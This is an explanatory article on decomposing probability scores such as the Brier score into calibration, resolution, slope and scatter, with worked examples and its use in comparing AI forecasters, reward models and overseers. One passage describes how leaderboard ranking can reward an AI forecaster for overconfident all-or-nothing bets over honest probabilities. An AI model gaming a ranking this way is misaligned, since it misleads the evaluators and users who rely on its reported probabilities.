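# Decomposing Probability Scores to Tell Apart AI Systems That Look Equally Accurate

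## Probability scores and what "equally accurate" means

A probability score rates forecasts such as "70% chance of rain" against what happened. The best-known score was introduced for weather forecasting in 1950, and researchers have since applied it to physicians, amateur sports forecasters and AI systems. The score is an average over many cases, so two systems can match to three decimal places even if one always gives moderate probabilities and the other gives extreme ones and is occasionally badly wrong.

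A *decomposition* splits the average score into parts that describe different kinds of error and skill. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the most widely used one in 1973. The psychologist J. Frank Yates added another in the early 1980s, and in 2021 Ville Satopää and colleagues introduced a statistical model that separates bias, information and noise. Calculating these parts isn't enough to establish how a system works or to predict how it will do on new cases.

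### Reports, outcomes and the Brier score

Take a system that looks at a case and reports a number between 0 and 1, its probability that some event happens or that some statement is true. The outcome is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The share of cases coded 1 is the *base rate*. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between reports and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − oᵢ)²

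where rᵢ is the report on case i, oᵢ is the outcome and N is the number of cases. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, total certainty in the wrong direction scores 1, and a system that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25.

Here are two invented systems on the same three cases, of which only the first turned out to be an event.

| Case | Outcome | Report of X | Squared error of X | Report of Y | Squared error of Y |
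|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.137 | 0.5 | 0.137 |

Both squared-error columns add up to 0.41, so both systems have a Brier score of 0.137. Almost all of X's loss comes from one prediction that was far off, while Y was moderately off every time.

Glenn Brier, who invented the score, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that under the grading schemes of the day, forecasters could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by stating what they expected. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as in the modern version. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. In modern units, the forecaster scored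 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and saying 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

### Why honest reports do best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. The squared error the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so only the honest report has the lowest expected score. A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*. A merely *proper* rule allows other reports to tie with the honest one for the best expected score. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while rounding up to 1 has an expected score of 0.30.

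The squaring matters because absolute error can reward dishonest reports. Under absolute error the expected loss is p + r(1 − 2p), a straight line in r, so the best report is always 0 or 1. The same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by honestly reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, both warn against absolute error for this reason.

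Transforming a strictly proper score can easily make it improper. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and described it as strictly proper. It is now the headline number on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for AI forecasters. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index reduces to absolute error, which is not a proper score, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the leaderboard, acknowledged the mistake. The ranking did not change, because taking a square root preserves the order of the scores.

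The Brier score is one of many strictly proper rules. Another common one, the logarithmic score, is the average logarithm of the probability a system gave to what happened. On the three cases above, X gets −0.415 and Y gets −0.459, where closer to zero is better, so two systems can tie on one proper score but not on another. Proper scores can also rank systems differently on real forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different strictly proper rule. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648 against 0.1653 for the log-trained copy), and the log-trained copy had the best log score.

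### Equal hit rate, equal score, equal rank

People call two systems "equally accurate" in at least three senses, and none of them implies the others.

*Hit rate* is the share of cases in which a report falls on the right side of 0.5. In the table, X has a hit rate of two in three and Y is right every time, although their Brier scores match. Forecasters can also have the same hit rate but different Brier scores. Kučinskas and colleagues describe a forecaster who reports 51% for every event and 49% for every non-event. This forecaster has a perfect hit rate but a Brier score of 0.2401, barely better than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%. Someone who reported 99% and 1% on the same cases would have the same hit rate and a Brier score of 0.0001. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that hit rate is not strictly proper, and they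 would use it as a sanity check at most.

Ranking models by score exaggerates small gaps between them. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, ranked seven language models on 40 questions. GPT-4o scored 0.140553 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.140631, so they received different ranks despite differing by less than 0.0001. The order of such close scores may change on a rerun. When Turtel and colleagues repeated two of their training conditions with three random seeds each, the average Brier scores were 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, reversing the earlier order.

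Competing for rank also weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities that a proper score provides. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 answering many questions that all depend on the coming US presidential election. Honest forecasts average over the two possible winners. A system that assumes one winner will do very badly about half the time and very well the other half, which gives it a better chance of finishing first. It is unclear whether current AI forecasters do anything like this, but a leaderboard that compares many of them will tend to put some lucky overconfident ones at the top.

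"Equally accurate" can also mean statistically tied. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. This is almost no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is zero, since small samples often produce statistical ties.

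Of these senses of "equally accurate", a decomposition can only be used with equal Brier scores, because its components add up to the Brier score. This sense also needs one more condition.

### The same cases

*External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) shows why with an example of two diagnosticians. Each estimated the probability that each patient in their own large pool had a certain disease. Diagnostician A's Brier score of 0.13 looks far better than Diagnostician B's 0.23, but only 10% of A's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of B's.

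To see what that does, consider a diagnostician who reports the same number c for every patient. If the base rate is b, the resulting score is

b(1 − b) + (c − b)²

The best constant report is therefore the base rate itself, and it scores b(1 − b). This quantity is the *outcome variance*, often called "uncertainty". The cases set it, and the diagnostician has no influence on it. For A's patients it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and for B's it is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Subtracting gives

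- Diagnostician A: 0.13 − 0.09 = +0.0400
- Diagnostician B: 0.23 − 0.2475 = −0.0175

A would have done better by writing "10%" on every chart and going home. B improved on the equivalent policy. Yates concludes that B is the more skilled of the two, the opposite of what the raw scores suggest. (He adds that even the constant policy takes some knowledge. A layperson asked about loan defaults would not know what constant to write down, and a banker would.)

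Subtracting the outcome variance does not fully solve the problem, because two pools with the same base rate can differ greatly in how predictable their cases are. Suppose one pool consists of fair coin tosses, and another is half obvious events and half obvious non-events. Both have a base rate of 50% and an outcome variance of 0.25. A forecaster can beat 0.25 on the coin tosses only by luck, while almost anyone can beat it on the obvious cases.

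Differences of this sort swamp differences between systems. Jenkins and Cardei asked how much of the variation in individual Brier scores came from which question a model was answering and how much from which model was answering. The question accounted for 85.2% and the model for 0.5%. With only seven models the second figure is rough, but on two other pools of questions the pattern was the same, if weaker. On ForecastBench, Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, puts the share due to question difficulty at 62%, and for that reason compares systems in pairs on questions that both have answered. (He is not the Murphy of the decomposition.)

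ForecastBench originally ranked entrants by their raw Brier scores, but stopped when entrants no longer answered the same questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain the replacement, which adjusts each score for the estimated difficulty of the question. The adjustment makes comparison possible where questions do not overlap, but it depends on a model of difficulty. When they wrote, GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no question in common, so the two could be compared only through other models.

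Average scores can rank forecasters oddly even when they all answer the same questions. Paleka and colleagues take 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.1. This happens because skill on near-even questions can lower the average more.

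### Forecasters, reward models and overseers

Three kinds of AI system make judgements that an evaluator can score in this way, and the outcome means something different for each.

A *forecaster* reports probabilities for events that have not yet happened, or whose result it cannot yet know. The outcome is how the question resolves under a rule written in advance. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the example of whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A statistical release on August 13 settles it. Questions can also be resolved incorrectly, and Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one automated way of resolving machine-written questions.

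A *reward model*, usually trained on human preferences, scores another model's outputs, and developers use the scores to train or select that model. Given two answers to the same prompt, the natural outcome is 1 if the human rater preferred the first and 0 if the rater preferred the second. Raw reward scores are not probabilities, so an evaluator has to convert them first. Because the outcome is itself a human judgement, a reward model could predict its raters perfectly and reproduce all their mistakes.

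An *overseer* is a person or model that judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. The outcome is 1 if the output was correct or acceptable. Determining this requires a more reliable source than the overseer, such as a test suite or a panel of experts. Without such a source, a Brier score can't be computed.

### What "strategy" can mean

To say that two systems with equal scores "use different strategies" is to make one of three claims.

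The weakest concerns the *pattern of reports*, meaning how widely they spread, how often they approach 0 or 1, and whether they run high or low. In the table, X's reports range from 0.2 to 0.9, while Y's stay between 0.4 and 0.7. Anyone can see this without knowing the outcomes.

A stronger claim is about how much of the case-to-case variation in a system's reports is *information*, meaning variation related to what happens, and how much is *noise*. Two systems might spread their reports equally widely, one because it picks up real differences between cases and the other because it answers erratically. Telling the two apart requires many observed outcomes.

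The strongest claim concerns the *evidence and computation behind the reports*, meaning what a system consults and how it turns that into a number. From here on, "strategy" means this unless otherwise specified. GPT-4.5 led the language models on ForecastBench's market questions in 2025, in a version of the test where the prompt included the current price on a prediction market. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, so it was mostly copying. Cassi AI's system, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If a system of that kind produced exactly the same numbers as GPT-4.5, the two would have the same pattern of reports and the same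 split between information and noise, but their strategies would still differ.

### The argument under test

Put together, these pieces give an argument that is easy to find attractive:

1. Two systems have equal Brier scores on the same cases.
2. Their components differ on those cases.
3. So the two systems use different strategies.
4. So their reliability will differ on new cases.

"Reliability" here has its everyday sense, how far someone can depend on a system's reports. (Allan Murphy used the word for one of his components, which goes by the name of miscalibration here.)

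Claims 1 and 2 are about measurement. The components in claim 2 might be miscalibration, the gap between reported probabilities and how often events happen, and resolution, how well the reports separate cases with different event frequencies. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* notes that an overconfident forecaster can still earn a good Brier score if it separates events from non-events well, and that its overconfidence is a problem for anyone who has to weigh its probabilities against costs.

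The step to claim 3 has a precedent in Yates, who argued that feedback alone was unlikely to change some components much, including resolution, because they reflect more than how a forecaster assigns numbers. To change them, a trainer would have to get the forecaster to use different information, or to use the same information differently. This suggests that a difference in those components is a sign of different information or a different use of it.

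Turtel and colleagues suggest that the make-up of a forecaster's error can matter even when overall scores are close: a noisy system with little bias may suit a user who can average many forecasts, and a steadier one may suit a user who acts on each forecast as it comes. For choices like this, Yates required the cases used for measurement to be representative of the cases the user cares about. Claim 4 matters in practice because it is a prediction about what happens when they are not.

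## Calibration and resolution

Two hypothetical systems each report the probability of an event in the same 100 cases, and the event occurs in 50 of them. System A reports 0.7 for half the cases and 0.3 for the other half. System B reports 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, each for a quarter of the cases.

| System | Report | Cases | Events | Event frequency | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
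| A | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.7 | 25 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

Each system's report is on the correct side of 0.5 in 70 cases, and each system has a Brier score of 0.21. A user can take System A's reports at face value, since the event happens 70% of the time when it reports 0.7. System B's reports are all too extreme by 0.1, an error that miscalibration measures. But the event happens in 20 of the 25 cases where System B reports 0.9, a higher proportion than in any group of System A's cases, and resolution measures this advantage.

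### Sanders's split

Yates credits the first decomposition of the Brier score to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who published it in 1963. Sanders grouped the cases by report. Suppose group k contains nₖ cases, all with the report rₖ, and the event happens in a fraction fₖ of them. Events in the group each have a squared error of (1 − rₖ)², and non-events have rₖ², so the group's mean squared error is

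fₖ(1 − rₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)rₖ² = fₖ − 2fₖrₖ + rₖ²

Adding and subtracting fₖ² turns the right-hand side into

fₖ(1 − fₖ) + (rₖ − fₖ)²

This is the same identity that showed why honest reports do best, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Weighting each group by its share of the cases gives the whole score:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − fₖ)²

The sum containing (rₖ − fₖ)² is the miscalibration. The sum containing fₖ(1 − fₖ) is the outcome variance that remains inside the groups, and Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, call it the refinement score. Lower is better for both. (The names are a mess. Sanders called the refinement score "resolution", a word Murphy later used for something that should be high, and Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, calls it "sharpness".)

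System A has a refinement score of 0.21 and no miscalibration. System B has a refinement score of 0.20 (the average of 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16) and miscalibration of 0.01.

A forecaster can influence the refinement score even though only outcomes appear in it because, as Yates points out, the forecaster's reports determine which cases are grouped together. The score reaches zero only if the forecaster never gives the same report for an event and a non-event.

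### Murphy's three terms

A refinement score of 0.20 might come from skilful sorting of hard cases or from poor sorting of easy ones. Murphy's decomposition takes out the part that depends only on the base rate, b. Write wₖ for nₖ/N, the share of cases in group k. The event frequencies average out to the base rate, so Σ wₖfₖ = b, and the refinement score is

Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b − Σ wₖfₖ²

Resolution is the spread of the event frequencies around the base rate:

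Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² = Σ wₖfₖ² − b²

Adding the two lines leaves b − b², or b(1 − b), which is the outcome variance. The refinement score is therefore the outcome variance minus the resolution, and Sanders's split becomes

Brier score = outcome variance + miscalibration − resolution

For the two systems this gives

- System A: 0.25 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.21
- System B: 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.21

System B's finer sorting earns it an extra 0.01 of resolution, and its exaggeration costs it the same amount.

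### Reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots the event frequency in each group against the report. A point lies on the diagonal when the report matches the frequency. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, draw one from 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, so that point sits a little above the diagonal. Forecasts between 20% and 39% were slightly too high, so their points sit just below it.

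Both of Murphy's terms that depend on the system are visible in the diagram. Miscalibration is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal. Resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. System B's points, at reports of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, are all 0.1 from the diagonal, and they are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 from the horizontal line. The averages have to be weighted by the number of cases at each point, which is why analysts usually print a bar chart of the reports underneath. (If nearly every report is different, the analyst must also sort similar reports into bins, which introduces errors of its own.)

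Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading the diagram horizontally, because a developer can change the probabilities a system reports but not how often the events happen. An overconfident system like B reports probabilities too close to 0 and 1, which the developer can correct by pulling them towards the middle. An underconfident system's reports need to move outwards, towards 0 and 1.

### Recalibration

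*Recalibration* replaces each report with the event frequency observed for that report, which moves every point horizontally onto the diagonal. System A's reports and its score of 0.21 do not change. System B's reports become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and its score improves to 0.20.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, uses recalibration to derive Murphy's result in a few lines, where Murphy had needed geometry and a series of quadratic equations. Siegert's version takes three Brier scores on the same cases: one for the reports as issued, one for the recalibrated reports and one for a forecaster who always reports the base rate. Then

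- miscalibration = issued score − recalibrated score
- resolution = base-rate score − recalibrated score
- outcome variance = base-rate score

For System B the three scores are 0.21, 0.20 and 0.25, which give 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25 as before. Miscalibration is how much worse a system scores because it assigns the wrong probabilities to its groups. Resolution is how much its grouping would improve on always forecasting the base rate if those probabilities were correct.

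No other relabelling of System B's reports could score better than 0.20 on these cases, because a relabelling can keep the groups apart or merge them but cannot split the 25 cases that all received 0.9. Yates similarly points out that one could calculate resolution even if the forecaster's categories were not numbers. For example, one could measure the resolution of a system that sorted cases into "red", "green" and "blue", but it would have no miscalibration to measure.

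System B is better only if its user can recalibrate it. Its score of 0.20 is calculated in hindsight, because the evaluator corrects the reports using the same outcomes they are then scored against. In practice, developers fit the correction on separate data, and it helps on later cases only if System B keeps exaggerating in roughly the same way. Someone with no record of System B's past reports has to use its new ones uncorrected, and gets a score of 0.21 from either system.

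Some evidence from people suggests that calibration is easier to improve than resolution. Yates describes a training experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on the components of their scores. Miscalibration fell, but resolution stayed about the same. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the trainees apparently heard a lot about how to interpret the calibration scores and little or nothing about resolution. In 1973, Sanders reviewed years of weather forecasts and found that miscalibration typically contributed much less to the Brier score than the refinement score did. Forecasts four days ahead were worse than next-day forecasts largely because they had less resolution.

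### Calibrated and useless, miscalibrated and informative

If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, calls these two extremes among well-calibrated experts the "useless" forecaster and the perfect one. The useless forecaster always gives the base rate, so all the cases fall in one group. Miscalibration and resolution are then both zero, and the score equals the outcome variance.

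Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve calibration without even knowing the base rate. Their randomised procedure uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and its miscalibration shrinks towards zero in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Foster and Hart conclude that a test for expertise should use the Brier score rather than calibration alone.

Yates gives the opposite case, in which two market analysts put the chance that a stock will rise at either 20% or 70%. The stocks Analyst A rates at 20% rise 20% of the time, and those rated at 70% rise 70% of the time. The stocks Analyst B rates at 20% always rise, and those rated at 70% never do. Yates would hire Analyst B, because an investor could make a fortune by buying the stocks B rates at 20% and selling those B rates at 70%.

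Yates did not calculate their scores. Suppose both analysts cover the same stocks and half of them rise.

| | Outcome variance | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Analyst B | 0.25 | 0.565 | 0.25 | 0.565 | 0 |

Analyst B has the highest possible resolution but a Brier score more than twice as bad as that of an analyst who always says 50%. Both figures are correct because they measure different things. An investor who has seen Analyst B's record can reverse the forecasts and never lose, while one who hasn't seen it will buy all the wrong stocks.

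Analyst B also shows that resolution does not measure how well reports rank events above non-events. Ranking is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher report than a randomly chosen non-event. Analyst B's AUC is 0, the worst possible value, but resolution does not depend on the order of the reports.

Some analysts would not credit Analyst B with this resolution. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) recalibrate under the restriction that the estimated event frequency may not fall as the reported probability rises. They argue that practitioners routinely dismiss a falling curve as an artefact, and that the restriction keeps small samples from producing spurious bumps. Under this rule, the best correction for Analyst B is to merge both groups and report 50% throughout. Resolution drops from 0.25 to 0, miscalibration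 becomes 0.315, and the Brier score is still 0.565. The restriction is sensible for a curve with a few small dips, but it would hide a developer's mistake of swapping the labels, which is easy to fix once noticed. Evaluators who report these components should state which recalibrations they allowed.

### Other proper scores

In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. DeGroot and Fienberg had a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1982. Here the score is a penalty, and s(r, q) is the expected penalty for reporting r when the true probability is q. An honest report, r = q, has the expected penalty e(q) = s(q, q), called the *entropy*. The extra expected penalty for reporting r instead is the *divergence*, d(r, q) = s(r, q) − e(q), which is never negative for a proper score.

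The mean penalty in group k is s(rₖ, fₖ), or e(fₖ) + d(rₖ, fₖ). A forecaster who always reported the base rate would have a mean penalty of s(b, fₖ) in that group, or e(fₖ) + d(b, fₖ). Because s is a straight line in its second argument, the average of s(b, fₖ) over all groups is simply e(b). Subtracting one forecaster's average from the other's gives

mean score = e(b) + average d(rₖ, fₖ) − average d(b, fₖ)

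For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(r, q) is (r − q)², so the decomposition reduces to Murphy's formula. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) extended the decomposition beyond categories to forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

The sizes of the terms depend on the score. Here are Systems A and B under the Brier score and the logarithmic score, with the sign of the logarithmic score reversed so that lower is better.

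| Score | System | Base-rate score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | A | 0.250 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Brier | B | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.210 |
| Logarithmic | A | 0.693 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.611 |
| Logarithmic | B | 0.693 | 0.033 | 0.106 | 0.620 |

The systems are no longer tied, and System A is ahead. After recalibration, System B would lead on both scores, with 0.587 against System A's 0.611 on the logarithmic score. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that recalibrating in hindsight gives the best available result under all proper scores at once. There is no such guarantee for reports as issued, and Bröcker warned that miscalibration in one system can outweigh poor resolution in another.

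We can explain the tie by considering users who act whenever a report exceeds some threshold t. They lose t if they act and the event does not happen, and 1 − t if they fail to act and it does. These losses make t the right threshold for a user who trusts the reports. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses an older result that expresses a proper score as a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally.

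Between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, Systems A and B serve their users equally well. Between 0.7 and 0.8, System B is better, because users of System A never act, while System B's 0.9 reports identify cases where acting is worthwhile. Between 0.8 and 0.9, System B is worse, because users still act on its 0.9 reports even though the event happens only 80% of the time. The gain and the loss cancel exactly, and the pattern is mirrored below 0.3. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so under that score the loss is larger than the gain.

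### What an equal score leaves free

Two systems scored on the same cases share the same outcome variance, so if their Brier scores are equal, any difference in miscalibration must come with an equal difference in resolution. System B is 0.01 higher than System A on both. Its higher resolution and worse calibration are therefore one finding rather than two, and the size of that difference is the gap between the two systems' Brier scores after recalibration.

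If two systems have the same Brier score on the same cases and both are perfectly calibrated, their resolutions must also be equal, and Murphy's split cannot tell them apart. Suppose System C reports 0.5 on 84 of the 100 cases, 42 of which are events. On the other 16 it reports 1 eight times and 0 eight times, and is always right. Its Brier score is 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.21, with miscalibration of 0 and resolution of 0.04, the same as System A on every term. But a user who needs a decision on every case should prefer System A, because it is right in 70 cases, while System C would be right in about 58 if coin tosses settled its 0.5s. A user who can act only when certain gets 16 usable answers from System C and none from System A.

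DeGroot's method of comparing calibrated experts explains why neither system is better for every decision. One expert is "at least as refined" as another if adding random noise to the first expert's reports could produce reports that behave like the second's. Everyone should then prefer the first expert, whatever decision they face. Many pairs of experts, including Systems A and C, cannot be ordered this way. Changing the score can still separate them, as System C has a logarithmic score of 0.582 and System A has 0.611. Foster and Hart likewise construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts that compare differently on refinement under the Brier score and another proper score.

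Two systems may contain different information even if they give the same reports equally often and with equal accuracy. Cases that get the same report can have very different true probabilities, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates out the resulting loss as "grouping". Two systems can also group different cases together. DeGroot has an example with two calibrated experts who only ever report 1/4 or 3/4. In every 16 cases, both say 3/4 nine times, both say 1/4 once, and they disagree six times. The event happens only when they agree, and it happens every time they do. Each expert has a Brier score of 0.1875, and all their Murphy terms are identical. Yet anyone who hears both experts knows the outcome for certain. The terms don't show this because they are calculated from each expert's record separately, while the extra information comes from comparing the two records case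 by case.

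## Slope, scatter and bias

Murphy's terms come from grouping the cases by report and looking at the outcomes. Yates instead grouped the cases by outcome and compared the reports for events with the reports for non-events. His method needs no bins, so it works even when every report is different. It also shows some differences that Murphy's three terms don't show.

### The covariance decomposition

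The mean squared difference between two quantities equals the variance of their difference plus the square of their average difference. For reports r and outcomes o, this gives

Brier score = Var(r − o) + bias²

where bias is the mean report minus the base rate. Expanding the variance gives Yates's decomposition:

Brier score = Var(o) + Var(r) + bias² − 2 Cov(r, o)

Var(o) is the outcome variance, b(1 − b). The covariance is positive if events tend to get higher reports than non-events. Write m₁ for the mean report among events and m₀ for the mean report among non-events. The overall mean report is bm₁ + (1 − b)m₀, so

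Cov(r, o) = bm₁ − b[bm₁ + (1 − b)m₀] = b(1 − b)(m₁ − m₀)

The cases determine b(1 − b), which leaves m₁ − m₀ as the system's contribution. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, call this difference the *slope*.

The variance of the reports also splits in two. Some of it exists because m₁ and m₀ differ, and this part equals slope² × outcome variance. No system with that slope can have less. The rest is *scatter*, the average variance of reports among cases with the same outcome. Putting everything together and collecting the terms that contain the outcome variance gives a compact version:

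Brier score = outcome variance × (1 − slope)² + scatter + bias²

Here are Systems A and B from the previous section, which both score 0.21.

| System | Mean report, events | Mean report, non-events | Slope | Variance of reports | Minimum variance | Scatter | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.0400 | 0.0064 | 0.0336 | 0 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.1000 | 0.0196 | 0.0804 | 0 |

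System B separates events from non-events more on average, but its reports also vary more within each outcome. The compact formula gives 0.1764 + 0.0336 for A and 0.1296 + 0.0804 for B, so both score 0.21. If two unbiased systems have the same Brier score on the same cases, the one with the higher slope must also have more scatter, so an evaluator should count the differences in slope and scatter as one finding.

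Yates displayed the components in a *covariance graph*, which has one column of points for non-events and another for events, with the reports on the vertical axis. A line joins the means of the two columns, and its steepness is the slope. The spread of points within each column shows the scatter. Bias is the vertical gap between this line and the diagonal at the base rate.

### Same evidence, different slopes

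Suppose two systems see the same evidence about 100 cases. The evidence supports a probability of 0.8 in half the cases and 0.2 in the other half. One system exaggerates and reports 0.9 or 0.1. The other is too cautious and reports 0.7 or 0.3. For comparison, a third system reports 0.8 or 0.2.

| System | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Slope | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.1024 |
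| Underconfident | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.0256 |
| Calibrated | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.0576 |

Murphy's three terms are identical for the first two systems because the miscalibration term squares the gap between report and frequency, so reports that are 0.1 too extreme raise it as much as reports that are 0.1 too modest. The terms alone therefore can't show which system is which, but a reliability diagram would, and so would the slopes, which differ by a factor of two.

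Slope can also be negative. The stock analyst whose 20% picks always rose and whose 70% picks never did has the highest possible resolution but a slope of −0.5, which shows that the forecasts are backwards.

Yates's terms can also fail to distinguish different systems. System C, which mostly reported 0.5 but was occasionally certain and right, had the same Murphy terms as System A. It also has the same slope, 0.16, and the same scatter, 0.0336.

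The overconfident system has twice the covariance of the underconfident one, although both have exactly the same evidence and the same AUC, 0.80. This counts against Yates's claim that the covariance "indexes the heart of forecasting skill". Covariance and resolution can also rank real systems in opposite orders. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) compared four systems on 76 questions from a geopolitical tournament. The system with the highest resolution had the lowest covariance, the least scatter and the worst overall score. Overly cautious reports would produce this combination.

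Some researchers nevertheless treat a higher slope as better, and *Effects of Different Missing Data Imputation Techniques*, a study of diabetes risk models, does so explicitly. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) show how this can mislead in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*. They fitted logistic regressions to simulated datasets of 50 or 100 cases and tested them on 100,000 new cases. Ordinary maximum likelihood produced the largest slopes whenever the predictors had any predictive value, but it had the worst Brier scores in every scenario. Ridge regression, which pulls reports towards the base rate, had slopes at least 20% smaller and the best Brier scores in all scenarios but one.

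Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new predictor by "integrated discrimination improvement". According to *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, this is the new model's slope minus the old model's. Replacing the calibrated system above with the overconfident one would therefore count as an improvement of 0.12, although the evidence is the same and the Brier score gets worse. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014) warns that the measure can favour poorly calibrated models. In its simulations, models with no new information appeared to improve even on the model that had generated the data.

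### Is scatter noise?

Yates suggested that scatter reflects how strongly a forecaster responds to things unrelated to the event. Yates and colleagues later named two likely causes, relying on weak cues and responding inconsistently to the same cue. If these were the only causes, a system that used only good evidence, and used it consistently, would have no scatter.

System A is such a system, with scatter of 0.0336. It gave 0.7 to 35 of the 50 events and 0.3 to the other 15. Its reports vary among events because sound evidence is sometimes misleading, and an event that looked unlikely should get a low report.

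The amount of scatter to expect from perfect calibration is easy to derive. If events happen with frequency r whenever the report is r, then the covariance of reports and outcomes equals the variance of the reports. So Var(r) = slope × outcome variance, and subtracting the minimum variance leaves

scatter = slope × (1 − slope) × outcome variance

This is zero only if the slope is 0 or 1, which for a calibrated system means that it always reports the same probability or predicts every outcome perfectly. For System A it is 0.16 × 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.0336, which is all of its scatter.

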